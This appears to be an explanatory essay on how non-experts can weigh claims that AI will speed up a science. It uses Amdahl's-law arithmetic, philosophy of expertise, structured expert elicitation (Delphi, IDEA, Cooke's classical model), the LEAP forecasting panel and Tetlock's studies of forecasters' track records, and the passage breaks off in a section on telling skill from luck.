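# How non-experts can judge claims that AI will speed up a science

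## What is being claimed, and why outsiders cannot check it

An acceleration claim is a claim that artificial intelligence (AI) is speeding up a science or will do so. Company heads, ministers and scientists make such claims about biology, chemistry, mathematics and sometimes research as a whole. The people who have to act on them, such as legislators setting a budget or forecasters advising a ministry, are mostly non-experts, meaning that they cannot judge the technical evidence directly, however much they know about other subjects. They have four main ways to decide how far to believe a claim. They can collect many experts' numerical judgements and combine them by a fixed procedure (structured expert elicitation). They can defer to people whose earlier predictions came true. They can get people who disagree to design a test together (adversarial collaboration). They can also read a probability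 off the price in a market where traders bet on the outcome (a prediction market).

Probably the best-known acceleration claim is Dario Amodei's prediction, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), that AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of biological and medical progress into 5 to 10. Amodei runs Anthropic, a leading AI company, and once worked as a biologist. The 5 to 10 years begin only when "powerful AI" exists, by which he means something like a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", able to design experiments and direct robots or people to run them.

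That forecast contains three different kinds of claim. The first, about a tool, is that AI systems this capable will exist, and that AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, is an early proof of principle. The second is about a stage of research. Amodei thinks biology advances mainly through new techniques for measuring or altering living things, such as CRISPR gene editing, that researchers find about one of these a year, and that powerful AI could find them ten times as fast. The third is about the whole field, and it depends on his statement about these techniques that "everything else in biology and medicine mostly follows from them". A computer scientist might be the right person to ask about the tool, but someone who runs clinical trials would be a better person to ask whether everything else follows.

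Governments also mix claims about tools with claims about the whole of science. On 24 November 2025 President Donald Trump (2025), in *Launching the Genesis Mission*, ordered the Department of Energy to build a national AI platform for research. Under the order, scientific models and AI agents will "test new hypotheses, automate research workflows, and accelerate scientific breakthroughs". The order contains no target figure, but a Department of Energy press release the same day, *Energy Department Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025), set the aim of doubling the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade.

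In February 2026 Darío Gil, the under secretary who leads the mission, predicted that research would speed up a hundredfold, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery* (2026). That summer the Department of Energy's *Genesis University Summit Breakout Summaries Report* (2026) paired the doubling goal with "compressing timelines for critical discoveries from years to months". Doubling over a decade means growth of about 7% a year. Cutting a discovery from two years to two months makes it twelve times faster. These figures could all be true if the hundredfold speedup applies to single tasks, the twelvefold to particular discoveries and the doubling to US research as a whole. But listeners have to guess which number applies to which level.

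### From a faster stage to a faster field

Some arithmetic helps with the guessing. Let a project take one unit of time, and let one stage take up a share p of it. AI makes that stage s times faster, so the stage now takes p/s, while everything else still takes 1 − p. The total speed-up is the old time divided by the new:

total speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. If a ten-year project spends three years on the stage in question (p = 30%) and AI makes that stage ten times faster, the three years shrink to 0.3 and the project takes 7.3 years, a total speed-up of 10/7.3, or about 1.37. If AI made the stage infinitely fast, the project would still take seven years, a speed-up of about 1.43. The difference between "ten times faster" and "instant" is less than four months over the whole project.

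The formula is more useful to a non-expert who uses the claimed speed-up for the field to calculate the smallest share of the work that AI would have to speed up.

| Claimed field speed-up | Share of the time AI must affect, if it makes that part instant | Share if it makes that part ten times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 50% | 56% |
| 10 times | 90% | 100% |
| 100 times | 99% | impossible |

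So to double American research, AI must speed up work that takes up at least half of total research time, including the time spent building, waiting and approving. For Amodei's tenfold increase, the share is at least nine tenths. He seems to recognise this, since he insists that he means AI that does nearly everything biologists do, rather than a tool for analysing data.

Amodei attributes more than half of biological progress to the major discoveries. Suppose the share is exactly half, and AI makes those discoveries ten times faster but changes nothing else. If the two halves add up, progress is 5.5 times as fast. If the rest has to wait for the discoveries, and takes half of the time today, progress is 1.8 times as fast. For progress to be ten times as fast, everything else, including animal studies, trials and regulatory approval, must speed up about as much as the discoveries do. In support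 of this, Amodei argues that treatments with large effects get through trials quickly, and that regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months.

A defender of a claim can fairly question the formula's assumptions. It treats the shares as fixed, but they may change over a decade. Amodei expects AI to find laboratory methods that replace slow animal experiments, which would shrink the part AI cannot speed up. The formula also assumes that the stages happen in sequence, and it covers only one project. A laboratory that runs five projects side by side gets five times the results per year without finishing any of them sooner. Amodei relies on this point when he concedes an "irreducible" number of experimental rounds but expects massive parallel work on top. The point holds where discoveries do not depend on one another and there are enough laboratories and patients.

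The remaining assumption, and perhaps the most important, is about success rates. If AI raises the share of projects that succeed from one in ten to one in five, the field doubles its output even if no stage gets faster. But a faster stage can produce no overall gain if it passes along weaker candidates that fail later. In drug research, for example, discovery got cheaper for decades without a matching rise in new drugs.

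Whether a science is speeding up also depends on what you count. In *Could AI slow science?*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor report that the rate of scientific publication grew 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress, on the measures they collect, stayed constant or slowed. They acknowledge that these measures are rough (one rates the AlphaFold paper as not disruptive). Still, as they aptly suggest, producing papers faster may be like adding lanes to a highway when the delay is at a toll booth. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field, identifies one such bottleneck, the gap between what AI can propose and what scientists have the resources to test.

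### The novice and the two experts

A non-expert cannot work out p and s from this arithmetic. They need someone who knows the field, and people who know the field disagree. Alvin Goldman (2001) states the philosophical problem in *Experts*. Two putative experts contradict each other, and a novice with no usable opinion of their own on the subject must decide which one to trust more. Goldman calls a statement esoteric if the novice cannot tell whether it is true, and exoteric if the novice can. Experts' arguments consist largely of esoteric statements.

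An example from physics shows how much an esoteric premise can hide. In *I got fooled by AI-for-science hype*, Nick McGreivy describes dozens of papers reporting that AI solved partial differential equations, which physicists use to simulate fluids and plasmas, faster than standard numerical methods, sometimes a million times faster. When McGreivy, then a doctoral student at Princeton, tried to build on this work, he found that the standard method in the comparison was often not the best one available, or that the comparison was not on equal terms. He and his adviser reviewed the papers on fluid mechanics and found that 60 of the 76 that claimed to beat a standard method (79%) had used such a weak baseline, including all the papers with large speed-ups. These were special-purpose models, so the count is little guide to the general AI agents of 2026. But nobody could have found the problem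 by reading the abstracts, and finding it took a specialist a good part of a doctorate. Johannes Brandstetter, who co-founded a company that provides AI-driven physics simulations, replied that AI might do better on complex industrial problems, so a novice still has to judge between two experts.

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice can use while remaining a novice:

- The arguments the experts exchange. A novice who cannot check the premises may still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves them standing. Goldman warns that a practised debater can fake this. Adversarial collaboration rests mainly on this kind of evidence, though the opponents have to agree on a test instead of winning a debate.
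- Agreement among other experts. Structured elicitation draws on it, and so do prediction markets, where the price pools many traders' opinions.
- Appraisal by third parties, including degrees and other credentials. Structured elicitation has its own version, in which the organisers test each expert on questions whose answers they already know.
- Interests and biases. Goldman cites a study of research on cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with company sponsors. Prediction markets try to supply a better interest by paying people for being right.
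- Track records. Deference to proven forecasters rests on these almost entirely, and Goldman thinks they may be the novice's best source.

Agreement among experts is the kind of evidence most easily misused, and Goldman uses probability theory to show why. Suppose an expert is twice as likely to endorse a claim if it is true as if it is false. A novice who started at 50% confidence should move to 67% after one endorsement, and to 80% after a second from an equally reliable expert who reasoned independently. But if the second expert is just as likely to repeat the first's endorsement whether the claim is true or false, the novice should stay at 67%, however many others do the same. Twenty officials who repeat a doubling target from one press release therefore count as one piece of evidence.

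Claimants' interests are easier to look up, at least for the claims above. Amodei's company sells the technology whose effects he predicts. *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, a paper from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, reports that the White House asked Congress for $1.2 billion for a new Energy Department office that would support the mission. McGreivy adds that individual scientists who use AI also benefit, receiving three times as many citations on average. These interests are a reason to want evidence that doesn't come from the claimants, though they don't make the claims false.

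Neil Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, argues that the whole list fails where novices most need it, because applying each item takes the expertise they lack. To know whether agreement counts as evidence, a novice must know whether the experts are suitably independent, and how much scientists ought to rely on one another varies between and within fields. Smooth rebuttals may come from skill in debate, and in long-running disputes both sides can have excellent credentials and accuse each other of conflicts of interest. Levy thinks people actually extend trust they already have, from a university to its professors or from a newspaper to the people it quotes. This works if they trusted the right institutions to begin with, but more diligence will not help if they didn't.

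Levy's main examples are climate change and COVID, where some parties set out to mislead. People who claim that AI will speed up a science are mostly more honest than that, but the point about independence still largely applies. Researchers who apply AI to science share incentives and seldom publish their failures, and outsiders cannot easily tell how much this has shaped what those researchers agree on.

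The objection is weaker against track records. Goldman's example is a prediction that an eclipse will be visible from Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Only an astronomer can assess it today, but anyone there will be able to check it on the day. If someone repeatedly gets such predictions right, a novice can see that they have some special knowledge without sharing any of it. Levy grants that some records are this plain, but says that disputes with plain records do not last, because people have already used the record to settle them. That seems right about the past, but a dispute over a forecast can last because its date has not come. In the meantime, a novice can insist on wording that anyone will be able to check when it does. This works for whether a regulator has approved a drug, but not for whether biology has advanced by fifty years. Levy ends by asking for institutions that bring the signs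 of trustworthiness into line with actual reliability, much as trade associations and stock exchanges did for commerce, and the four methods are reasonable candidates.

### Putting a date and a number on a claim

A forecaster has to state probabilities to build a record that outsiders can judge. "AI will transform chemistry" is too vague to be clearly wrong. Forecasts that give an event a 70% chance of happening by 2030 can be tested, but only in bulk, because one failure proves little. If a forecaster makes a hundred 70% forecasts and only forty come true, the forecaster is badly calibrated, meaning that the stated probabilities don't match how often the events happen.

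The Brier score for a set of forecasts is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. If ten laboratories each announce an AI breakthrough and two of the ten hold up, an enthusiast who gave every announcement 90% scores 0.65, and a cautious forecaster who gave every one 20% scores 0.16. A well-informed forecaster who gave 60% to the two that held up and 10% to the other eight scores 0.04. The cautious forecaster is perfectly calibrated, since 20% of the announcements held up. The well-informed forecaster is not, since everything rated at 60% came true, but still scores better because those forecasts separated the good announcements from the bad.

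Scoring a claim requires resolution criteria, a written rule for what outcome, by what date, will count as yes or no. The Genesis doubling goal has a date, late 2035, but few other criteria. By November 2026, Clare Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, described the goal as doubling "scientific productivity", a looser phrase than the original. The executive order requires a yearly report on such things as publications and prototypes but sets no baseline for comparison. Nextgov's *Energy expects Genesis Mission will double R&D productivity in coming decade* (2026) calls the measurable outcomes "myriad" and reports that Gil put the creation of AI models tailored to science among the most important, though that measures progress on tools and the goal is for science as a whole. The choice of measure could even do harm, as Karthik Duraisamy (2026) warns in *Some insights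 from the Genesis Mission University Summit 02/18*, because doubling productivity by volume would bury real discoveries under low-quality papers.

Parts of the programme come closer to something a forecaster could score. IFP notes that one of the mission's 26 challenges aims to halve the schedule for nuclear reactors and cut their operating costs by more than half. Someone would still have to specify which reactors count, what baseline to compare them with, and who decides whether the goal has been met. Amodei's forecast is harder to score because its 5 to 10 years begin when powerful AI arrives, and people could argue for years about whether that has happened.

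Narrowing a claim makes it easier to check but less useful to Congress. Whether AI halves the time to design a reactor component, for example, might be known within a couple of years, but the answer would show only how much AI speeds up that stage. Congress wants to know about the whole field, and that question won't be resolved until 2035, after Congress has spent the money.

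## Asking many experts in a structured way

Someone who runs a medicinal chemistry group knows roughly how many months the group spends making molecules, how many of those months produce nothing useful, and which delays no software could remove. A non-expert needs facts like these to estimate p and s, but papers and press releases seldom contain them. Defenders of structured expert elicitation argue that because no dataset covers the next fifteen years of a science, the judgement of people who work in it is the closest thing to evidence available.

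The same defenders think that governments usually ask for this judgement badly. For example, a minister invites five professors to a meeting, the most senior speaks first, and the others adjust what they were going to say. One calls a breakthrough "likely" and means 60%, another uses the same word for 90%, and nobody writes down a number to check against what later happens. A procedure can remove these errors without much effort, though the experts may still be wrong about the science. The organisers can make the experts write numbers before they talk, ask for a range as well as a best guess, test the experts on questions with known answers, and fix the rule for combining the results in advance.

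### Answering in rounds

The oldest such procedure is Delphi, which Norman Dalkey, Olaf Helmer and others developed in the 1950s at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute that then worked mainly for the Air Force. Each expert fills in a questionnaire alone. The organisers then send everyone an anonymous summary, usually with the median, the range covering the middle half of the answers, and the reasons people gave for unusual answers. The experts answer again, and the process repeats until the answers stop changing.

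In an early trial of Delphi, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cut American munitions output by a given amount. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000. After five rounds, they ranged from about 170 to 360. Nobody ever found out the true number, so the trial shows that Delphi produces agreement but not whether it produces accuracy. People may move towards the median because they have learned something or because they dislike standing out, and we can't tell which from the estimates alone.

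The IDEA protocol, which Mark Burgman, Anca Hanea and colleagues at the University of Melbourne developed in the 2010s, drops the search for agreement. The letters stand for its steps:

- **Investigate.** Each expert looks into the question and privately gives the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best estimate, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two ends. The ends come first so that the best estimate doesn't become an anchor for them.
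- **Discuss.** The organisers show everyone the estimates without names. A facilitator gets the group to compare evidence and agree on what the question means.
- **Estimate.** Each expert privately revises the numbers, with no pressure to converge.
- **Aggregate.** The organisers rescale the ranges to a common confidence level and combine them, usually by a plain average.

The discussion probably helps mostly by exposing misunderstandings. Suppose the question is how much AI will shorten the time needed to find a drug candidate by 2030. Half the group may measure that time from when a company picks a biological target, and the other half from when it starts looking for one. In a postal survey, their different estimates would look like a disagreement about AI.

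### Testing the experts first

In its plain form, IDEA gives every expert the same weight. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who spent many years at Delft University of Technology, thought the organisers should first find out which experts make good estimates. His "classical model" mixes the questions that matter with seed questions, whose answers the organisers know or will soon know and the experts don't. For every question, each expert gives three values, which they think the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These 5/50/95% quantiles divide the possible answers into four bands. If the expert is well calibrated, about 5% of the true values should fall in the bottom band, 45% in each of the two middle bands and 5% in the top one.

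The calibration score measures how well the true values fit that pattern:

calibration score = 1 − F(2N · I(s, p))

N is the number of seed questions. The list p holds the expected shares, (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05), and the list s holds the shares of true values that fell in each band. I(s, p) is the relative information, which measures the distance between the two lists. It is the sum of s · ln(s/p) over the four bands, with an empty band counted as zero. F is the cumulative distribution function of the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom (the number of bands minus one). It gives the probability that luck alone would produce a distance no greater than this. The score is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a distance at least this large. It runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

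Here are four imaginary experts who each answered ten seed questions:

| True values in each band, bottom to top | I(s, p) | 2N · I | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.044 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| 0, 5, 5, 0 | 0.105 | 2.11 | 0.55 |
| 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.751 | 15.0 | 0.002 |
| 0, 0, 10, 0 | 0.799 | 16.0 | 0.001 |

The expert in the third row is overconfident, because their ranges were supposed to miss one answer in ten and missed six. The expert in the second row is, if anything, too cautious, but is penalized little for this because ten questions can barely distinguish a 90% range from a 100% one. The last expert's ranges contained every answer, but the truth was always above the middle value, so this expert consistently estimates too low.

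A calibration score alone would reward experts for giving very wide ranges, so Cooke adds an information score. For each seed question, the organisers take the smallest interval that covers every expert's values and the true answer, and extend it by 10% at each end. They compare the expert's forecast with a flat forecast, which spreads probability evenly over this interval. If the extended interval runs from 0 to 100, an expert who answers 5, 50 and 95 scores zero, because those answers match the flat forecast. An expert who answers 40, 50 and 60 scores about 1.15. An expert's information score is the average over all seed questions.

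An expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score times their information score, and is zero if their calibration score falls below a cut-off. The organisers score the combined forecast as if it came from one more expert, and choose the cut-off that gives it the best score. Calibration scores differ by factors of hundreds and information scores by factors of two or three, so calibration mostly determines the weights. If the cautious expert in the first row has an information score of 0.5 and the overconfident expert in the third row has 1.5, the cautious expert still gets more than 99% of the weight.

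*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) covers 49 studies in which 530 experts answered 580 questions from their own fields, all with answers that could be checked. About three quarters of the experts would fail the calibration test at the usual 5% level. A non-expert who hears a confident range from a specialist should probably widen it.

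### Do the weights improve the forecast?

Weights built from seed questions will naturally look good on those same questions. Colson and Cooke (2017) reviewed 33 of these studies in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* and found that performance weights beat equal weights on the seed questions in all but one. A harder test uses questions that played no part in setting the weights. Nobody can measure the quantities these studies estimate, so researchers usually hold back some of the seed questions for this test.

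Robert Clemen tried this first, removing one question at a time, recalculating the weights and predicting the missing answer. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be luck. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage across 28 studies, but none when they later looked at 40.

Cooke replied that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights. Each removal shifts weight towards whoever was wrong about the removed question. In Cooke's example, one expert says a coin lands heads 80% of the time and another says 20%. The record shows equal numbers of heads and tails, so the two experts deserve equal weight, and their combined forecast is a correct 50%. If one tail is removed, the remaining record favours the first expert by four to one. The combined forecast then gives tails only a 32% chance, and the analyst tests it on the removed tail.

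Colson and Cooke therefore set the weights on 80% of the seed questions, tested them on the remaining 20%, and repeated this for every possible split. Performance weights did better in 26 of the 33 studies. Cooke and colleagues found the same in 42 of a larger set of 49. To test whether the differences between experts were just noise, they also shuffled the answers within each panel to create scrambled experts. If skill did not persist from one question to the next, the real panel's average calibration should have exceeded that of 95% of its shuffled versions in about two or three of the 49 studies. It did so in 20.

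*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis*, a 2022 paper that reviews Cooke's early tests, also notes that the measure used in these comparisons is the same product of calibration and information that sets the weights, which may favour Cooke's method. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) reports Bolger and Rowe's criticism that ten seed questions are far too few, since detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements. That's a fair point about experts of similar skill, but in Colson and Cooke's 33 studies the best expert's calibration score was typically hundreds of thousands of times the worst one's, and ten questions are enough to detect a gap that large.

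A newer objection is that the answers to seed questions often share a cause. If all ten questions concern laboratory output in the same year and a pandemic closed the laboratories, that one surprise can put a well-calibrated expert in the last row of the table. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, showed in simulations that such links can make the test reject up to 68% of well-calibrated experts when it should reject 5%. In three real studies with 18 to 21 seed questions, Calleo estimated that the questions carried as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones, although the results for individual experts depended on how Calleo modelled the links.

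On balance, the weights seem to help. On held-out questions in the 49 studies, the weighted forecasts were slightly worse calibrated than the equal-weight ones (average scores of 0.43 and 0.54) but much narrower. A large part of the gain, though, comes from pooling the experts' whole probability distributions and taking the middle, instead of following the common practice of averaging their best guesses. Cooke and colleagues found that the error from averaging best guesses was 1.46 times as large as the error from equal-weight pooling, and 1.65 times as large as the error from performance-weighted pooling. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The answer was 200. A few very high guesses pulled the average of their best guesses up to 533, while both pooled forecasts were close to 200.

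For an acceleration claim, the main difficulty is finding seed questions that resemble the target. Organisers could ask drug chemists how many molecules from AI-based programmes entered trials last year, or how long a typical project took to reach that point. Good answers would show that an expert knows the present state of the field and is honest about uncertainty. Nobody has shown that experts who answer such questions well also make good forecasts for 2035, since the held-out tests compare seed questions only with other seed questions. The method also takes time. Hanea and Nane, in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, describe it as fairly demanding, and Cooke and colleagues name the shortage of qualified analysts as the biggest obstacle.

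### Panels that looked decades ahead

Delphi panels have been forecasting science for long enough that people can now check their early forecasts. In 1964 Helmer and Theodore Gordon published a RAND study in which 82 experts estimated when dozens of developments would arrive, some of them half a century away. The panels did reasonably well on organ transplants, which they expected in the early 1970s, and on large databases that many people could search, which they expected around 1980. But they expected automatic translation in the early 1970s, fusion power in the 1980s, people on Mars by about 1985, and general immunisation against bacterial and viral diseases in the 1990s. Useful automatic translation arrived decades late, and the other three haven't happened.

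The forecasts that missed depended on more than a sound idea. Once rockets worked, getting to Mars was mostly a matter of money and engineering, and a general vaccine would have required a whole field to succeed rather than one technique. Experts can be right that an idea is sound and still be wrong about when everything else it needs will be ready. People can make the same mistake when they infer from one AI tool that a whole field will speed up.

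Japan has the longest national record. Its government ran its first Delphi survey of science and technology in 1971, asking thousands of specialists about several hundred possible developments, and has repeated the survey about every five years since. When Japanese researchers reviewed the 1971 topics a couple of decades later, they judged that roughly two thirds had come about at least in part, and less than a third in full. The success rate therefore depends heavily on how the partly realized topics are counted. Written resolution criteria are meant to prevent vague verdicts like "at least in part", and a later panel of specialists may be generous to an earlier one. The surveys also mainly collected dates, so they can't show whether developments the experts called 70% likely happened 70% of the time.

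### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The most ambitious current attempt to do better is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) started in June 2025. Each month the panelists answer five or six questions and explain their answers, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). The organisers write the criteria for judging the answers beforehand and pay prizes for accuracy. They plan to repeat questions over at least three years to see how views change. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (FRI, 2026) reports the first repeat. Among experts who answered both times, the share who thought AI's most likely impact by 2040 was that of a "technology of the century", such as electricity, rose from 38% to 53% in nine months.

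In its first three waves the panel had 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. There were also 60 superforecasters, generalists with unusually accurate records in earlier forecasting tournaments, and about 1,400 members of the public. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement that focuses heavily on AI, made up 14% of the original invitation list but 28% of respondents, while staff of leading AI laboratories made up 18% of the list but 8% of respondents. Murphy and colleagues weighted the answers to correct for these differences and found that the main results barely changed. The weights are based on panelists' backgrounds, not their forecasting accuracy, so LEAP is closer to a careful survey than to Cooke's model, at least until enough questions have resolved to score the panelists.

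The second wave, "AI for Science", ran from 18 August to 15 September 2025 with 277 experts. It included questions on electricity use, the limits of AI systems and a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics, as well as two that bear directly on claims that AI will speed up science.

LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked what percentage of sales of recently approved US drugs, meaning those approved in the year in question or the year before, would come from AI-discovered drugs. A drug counts as AI-discovered if the company's account of how it found the drug mentions at least one significant use of AI, and five outside specialists vote on unclear cases. The median expert predicted 1.6% for 2027, 5% for 2030 and 25% for 2040. The public predicted 15% for 2040 and superforecasters 45%. This was one of the few subjects on which superforecasters expected more from AI than the experts did.

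The other asked what share of papers in physics, materials science and medicine would be "AI-engaged" in 2030, meaning that the abstract contains at least one term from a list of AI keywords. The figures for 2022 were about 3%, 2% and 3%. The median expert predicted 25%, 30% and 30%.

The experts behind these medians disagreed widely. For drugs in 2040, a quarter of them gave 10% or less and another quarter gave 50% or more, so a legislator who quotes "25% by 2040" is using a number far from what half the panel expected. Disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the total spread (52%), and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the rest. On AI-engaged papers, the lowest tenth of experts expected less than 10% and the highest tenth more than 70%.

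The forecasters' written reasons are often more useful than their numbers, because they show where people disagree. On drugs, the low forecasters cited the more than ten years needed for trials and approval, while the high ones expected AI to be standard equipment in every company by 2040. Some of the gap came from different readings of the term "AI". One low forecaster asked whether older statistical methods such as random forests would count, and a high one assumed they would.

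Both questions measure adoption rather than speed-up, so the forecasts put only a loose limit on how much faster a field can move. If every drug company used AI in one significant step by 2040 and the number of new drugs stayed the same, the answer to the drug question would be 100%. The count in the paper question could even fall as AI use spreads. One panelist expected AI to become so common "that its use will be assumed--like the use of a computer", in which case abstracts would stop mentioning it.

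LEAP recruited people who know about AI, economics and policy, but it had no category for chemists, biologists or people who run clinical trials. On the drug question, many of its experts were themselves non-experts, who knew more than a legislator about what AI can do but not necessarily about why drugs fail.

### A question that changed on the way to the report

In LEAP's first wave, the organisers described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI's feats include collapsing years of research into days and weeks. The organisers asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23%. When Murphy and colleagues first released their report in November 2025, they presented this predicted share of panelists as a 23%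 chance that the rapid scenario would be the closest match.

Those are different quantities, as the blogger titotal explained in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. Suppose a panelist thinks rapid progress has a 10% chance, expects 90% of colleagues to recognise it if it comes, and expects 10% of them to choose it even if it doesn't. The right answer to the question is then 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 10% = 18%, nearly double the chance the panelist gives to rapid progress. Nobody can tell how many panelists worked this out, but one superforecaster among them admitted misreading the question.

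The team corrected the report, which now says the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. They argued that the question itself was sound because a forecast of "rapid progress" can't be scored unless someone rules on whether it happened, and a future vote of the panel would do that. They also said, fairly, that none of their main findings depended on the question. titotal suggested asking each expert for a personal probability and adding a scoreable question beside it, which seems right. This would have taken the panelists a few minutes and given a clear meaning to the number in the report that came closest to an acceleration claim.

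METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asked about acceleration more directly in a 2025 pilot. It asked fewer than two dozen AI experts and superforecasters how likely it was that, by 2029, AI research itself would speed up enough to fit about three years of progress at the recent pace into one. The median expert said about 20% and the median superforecaster about 8%. Policymakers want forecasts like this, which specify how much a field will speed up and by when. But the groups were so small that inviting two or three different people could have changed either median considerably.

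### How much a bigger panel adds

It is tempting to conclude that METR's pilot needed a few hundred more people. The usual argument for large panels is that individual errors cancel out, and they do so fully only if they are independent. Suppose each expert's error has the same variance, and any two experts' errors have correlation r, so that r = 0 means they err independently and r = 1 means they all make the same mistake. The variance of the average of n experts is then (1 + (n − 1)r)/n times that of one expert. With independent errors it would be 1/n. So n correlated experts are worth as much as

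n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones.

| Experts asked | Worth, if r = 0.1 | Worth, if r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| 20 | 6.9 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 |
| 277 (LEAP's science wave) | 9.7 | 3.3 |

The number can never exceed 1/r. At r = 0.3, a hundred experts are worth about three, and so are a thousand.

Nobody knows r for forecasts about AI in 2040. Cooke and colleagues note that earlier analyses of dependence rarely found large error correlations, but those data came from engineering and risk studies with measurable answers. Experts on AI read the same announcements and try the same models, so their errors may be more correlated. The procedure can also introduce shared errors, since LEAP gives every panelist the same background sheet. For a question about work done with AI, the sheet put current use at 2% of US work hours. A later version of the source study gave a range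 of 1.6% to 6.6%, with a midpoint of about 4%, so everyone may have started from a figure half as large as the right one. The sheet surely prevented worse mistakes by people who had no idea of the figure. Discussion rounds in IDEA involve the same tradeoff between preventing individual mistakes and introducing shared ones.

The spread of answers doesn't reveal r either. An error shared by all 277 experts shifts every answer by the same amount and leaves the spread unchanged. Wide disagreement, as on drug sales, shows that there is a lot of individual error, but not how much error is shared. LEAP found that computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers give much the same forecasts. This is equally consistent with the four groups reaching the same conclusion separately and with all of them having read the same things.

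A panel that already has a few dozen members gains more from adding a different kind of expert than from adding more of the same kind. For example, 277 AI specialists whose errors correlate at r = 0.3 are worth 3.3 independent forecasters. Another 200 like them would add about a hundredth of a forecaster, while a dozen people who run clinical trials would add 2.8 if their errors were just as correlated with one another but unrelated to those of the AI specialists. That is an idealised case, and the organisers would have to weight the two groups separately, because the twelve would barely affect a simple average of all 289 members.

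## Trusting those who have been right before

A legislator who has one forecast from 277 AI specialists and another from a dozen people who run clinical trials can decide how much to rely on each without knowing either field. The legislator can look up what each group predicted before and count how many predictions were right and how many were wrong, just as anyone in Santa Fe can check the prediction of Goldman's astronomer by looking at the sky.

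The case for this is strong. A good debater or an impressive CV can fool a novice, but a forecaster who wrote down a probability in advance can't improve it afterwards. Counting also costs little, and forecasters who know that somebody is counting have a reason to say what they really think. Still, anyone who defers to a forecast about a science because of the forecaster's record has to accept four premises:

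1. Somebody can measure how accurate the person's past forecasts were.
2. The accuracy came from skill, not luck.
3. The skill carries over to a new subject and a longer time span.
4. The person is answering the question that the non-expert needs answered, or one very like it.

All four hold for an astronomer predicting an eclipse, but they are much less certain for someone predicting that AI will fit decades of biology into a few years.

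### Counting hits and misses

The psychologist Philip Tetlock showed that outsiders can score experts even in politics, a messy subject. He followed 284 experts from politics, universities, business and journalism for 20 years, ending in 2003, according to WNYC's *The Guessing Game*. Collins describes the method in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*. For each question, experts split ten points among three possible answers according to how likely each seemed. The answers might be that economic growth would be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. Tetlock scored the forecasts for calibration and discrimination, which rewards putting high probabilities on things that happen and low ones on things that don't.

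Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* gives a total of about 28,000 predictions. WNYC's figure of more than 82,000 is roughly what you get by counting the three probabilities separately. The average expert did only slightly better than someone who gave every answer the same probability, and slightly worse than a simple rule that predicted more of the same. Experts did no better in their own specialty than outside it, though they were more confident there.

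The economist Bryan Caplan objects that Tetlock left out silly answers, which made random guessing look good. Experts would have done far better than random guessing on whether the economy would grow by a million per cent, and they did easily beat a group of Berkeley undergraduates. This is a good defence of expertise in general, but it helps less with acceleration claims, because a legislator weighing one has already ruled out the silly answers and has to choose among plausible ones.

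The experts' style of thinking did affect how well they forecast. Tetlock called those who apply one big idea to everything hedgehogs, and those who combine many small and sometimes conflicting ideas foxes. Foxes scored better on both measures. When events surprised them, foxes moved their probabilities 59% as far as probability theory required, and hedgehogs only 19%. Someone who is certain that intelligence is the only bottleneck in biology is probably a hedgehog, and so is someone certain that biology is too messy for computers to help much. Hedgehogs' forecasts can still be useful when averaged. Their average beat 95% of individual hedgehogs and was about as accurate as the foxes' average.

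Tetlock could do all this only because he made people give numbers. Vague forecasts leave room for excuses, and *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) lists two common ones: the event almost happened, or it will happen eventually. Tetlock's experts often defended their own wrong forecasts as near misses, but almost none of them excused other people's near misses. For claims that AI will speed up a science, the second excuse is the bigger problem because people can use it to defend any claim that has no date.

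### Telling skill from luck

If 1,000 people each guess the results of five coin tosses, about 31 of them will get all five right. So a good record by itself is little proof of skill, and the useful test is whether the same people do well again.

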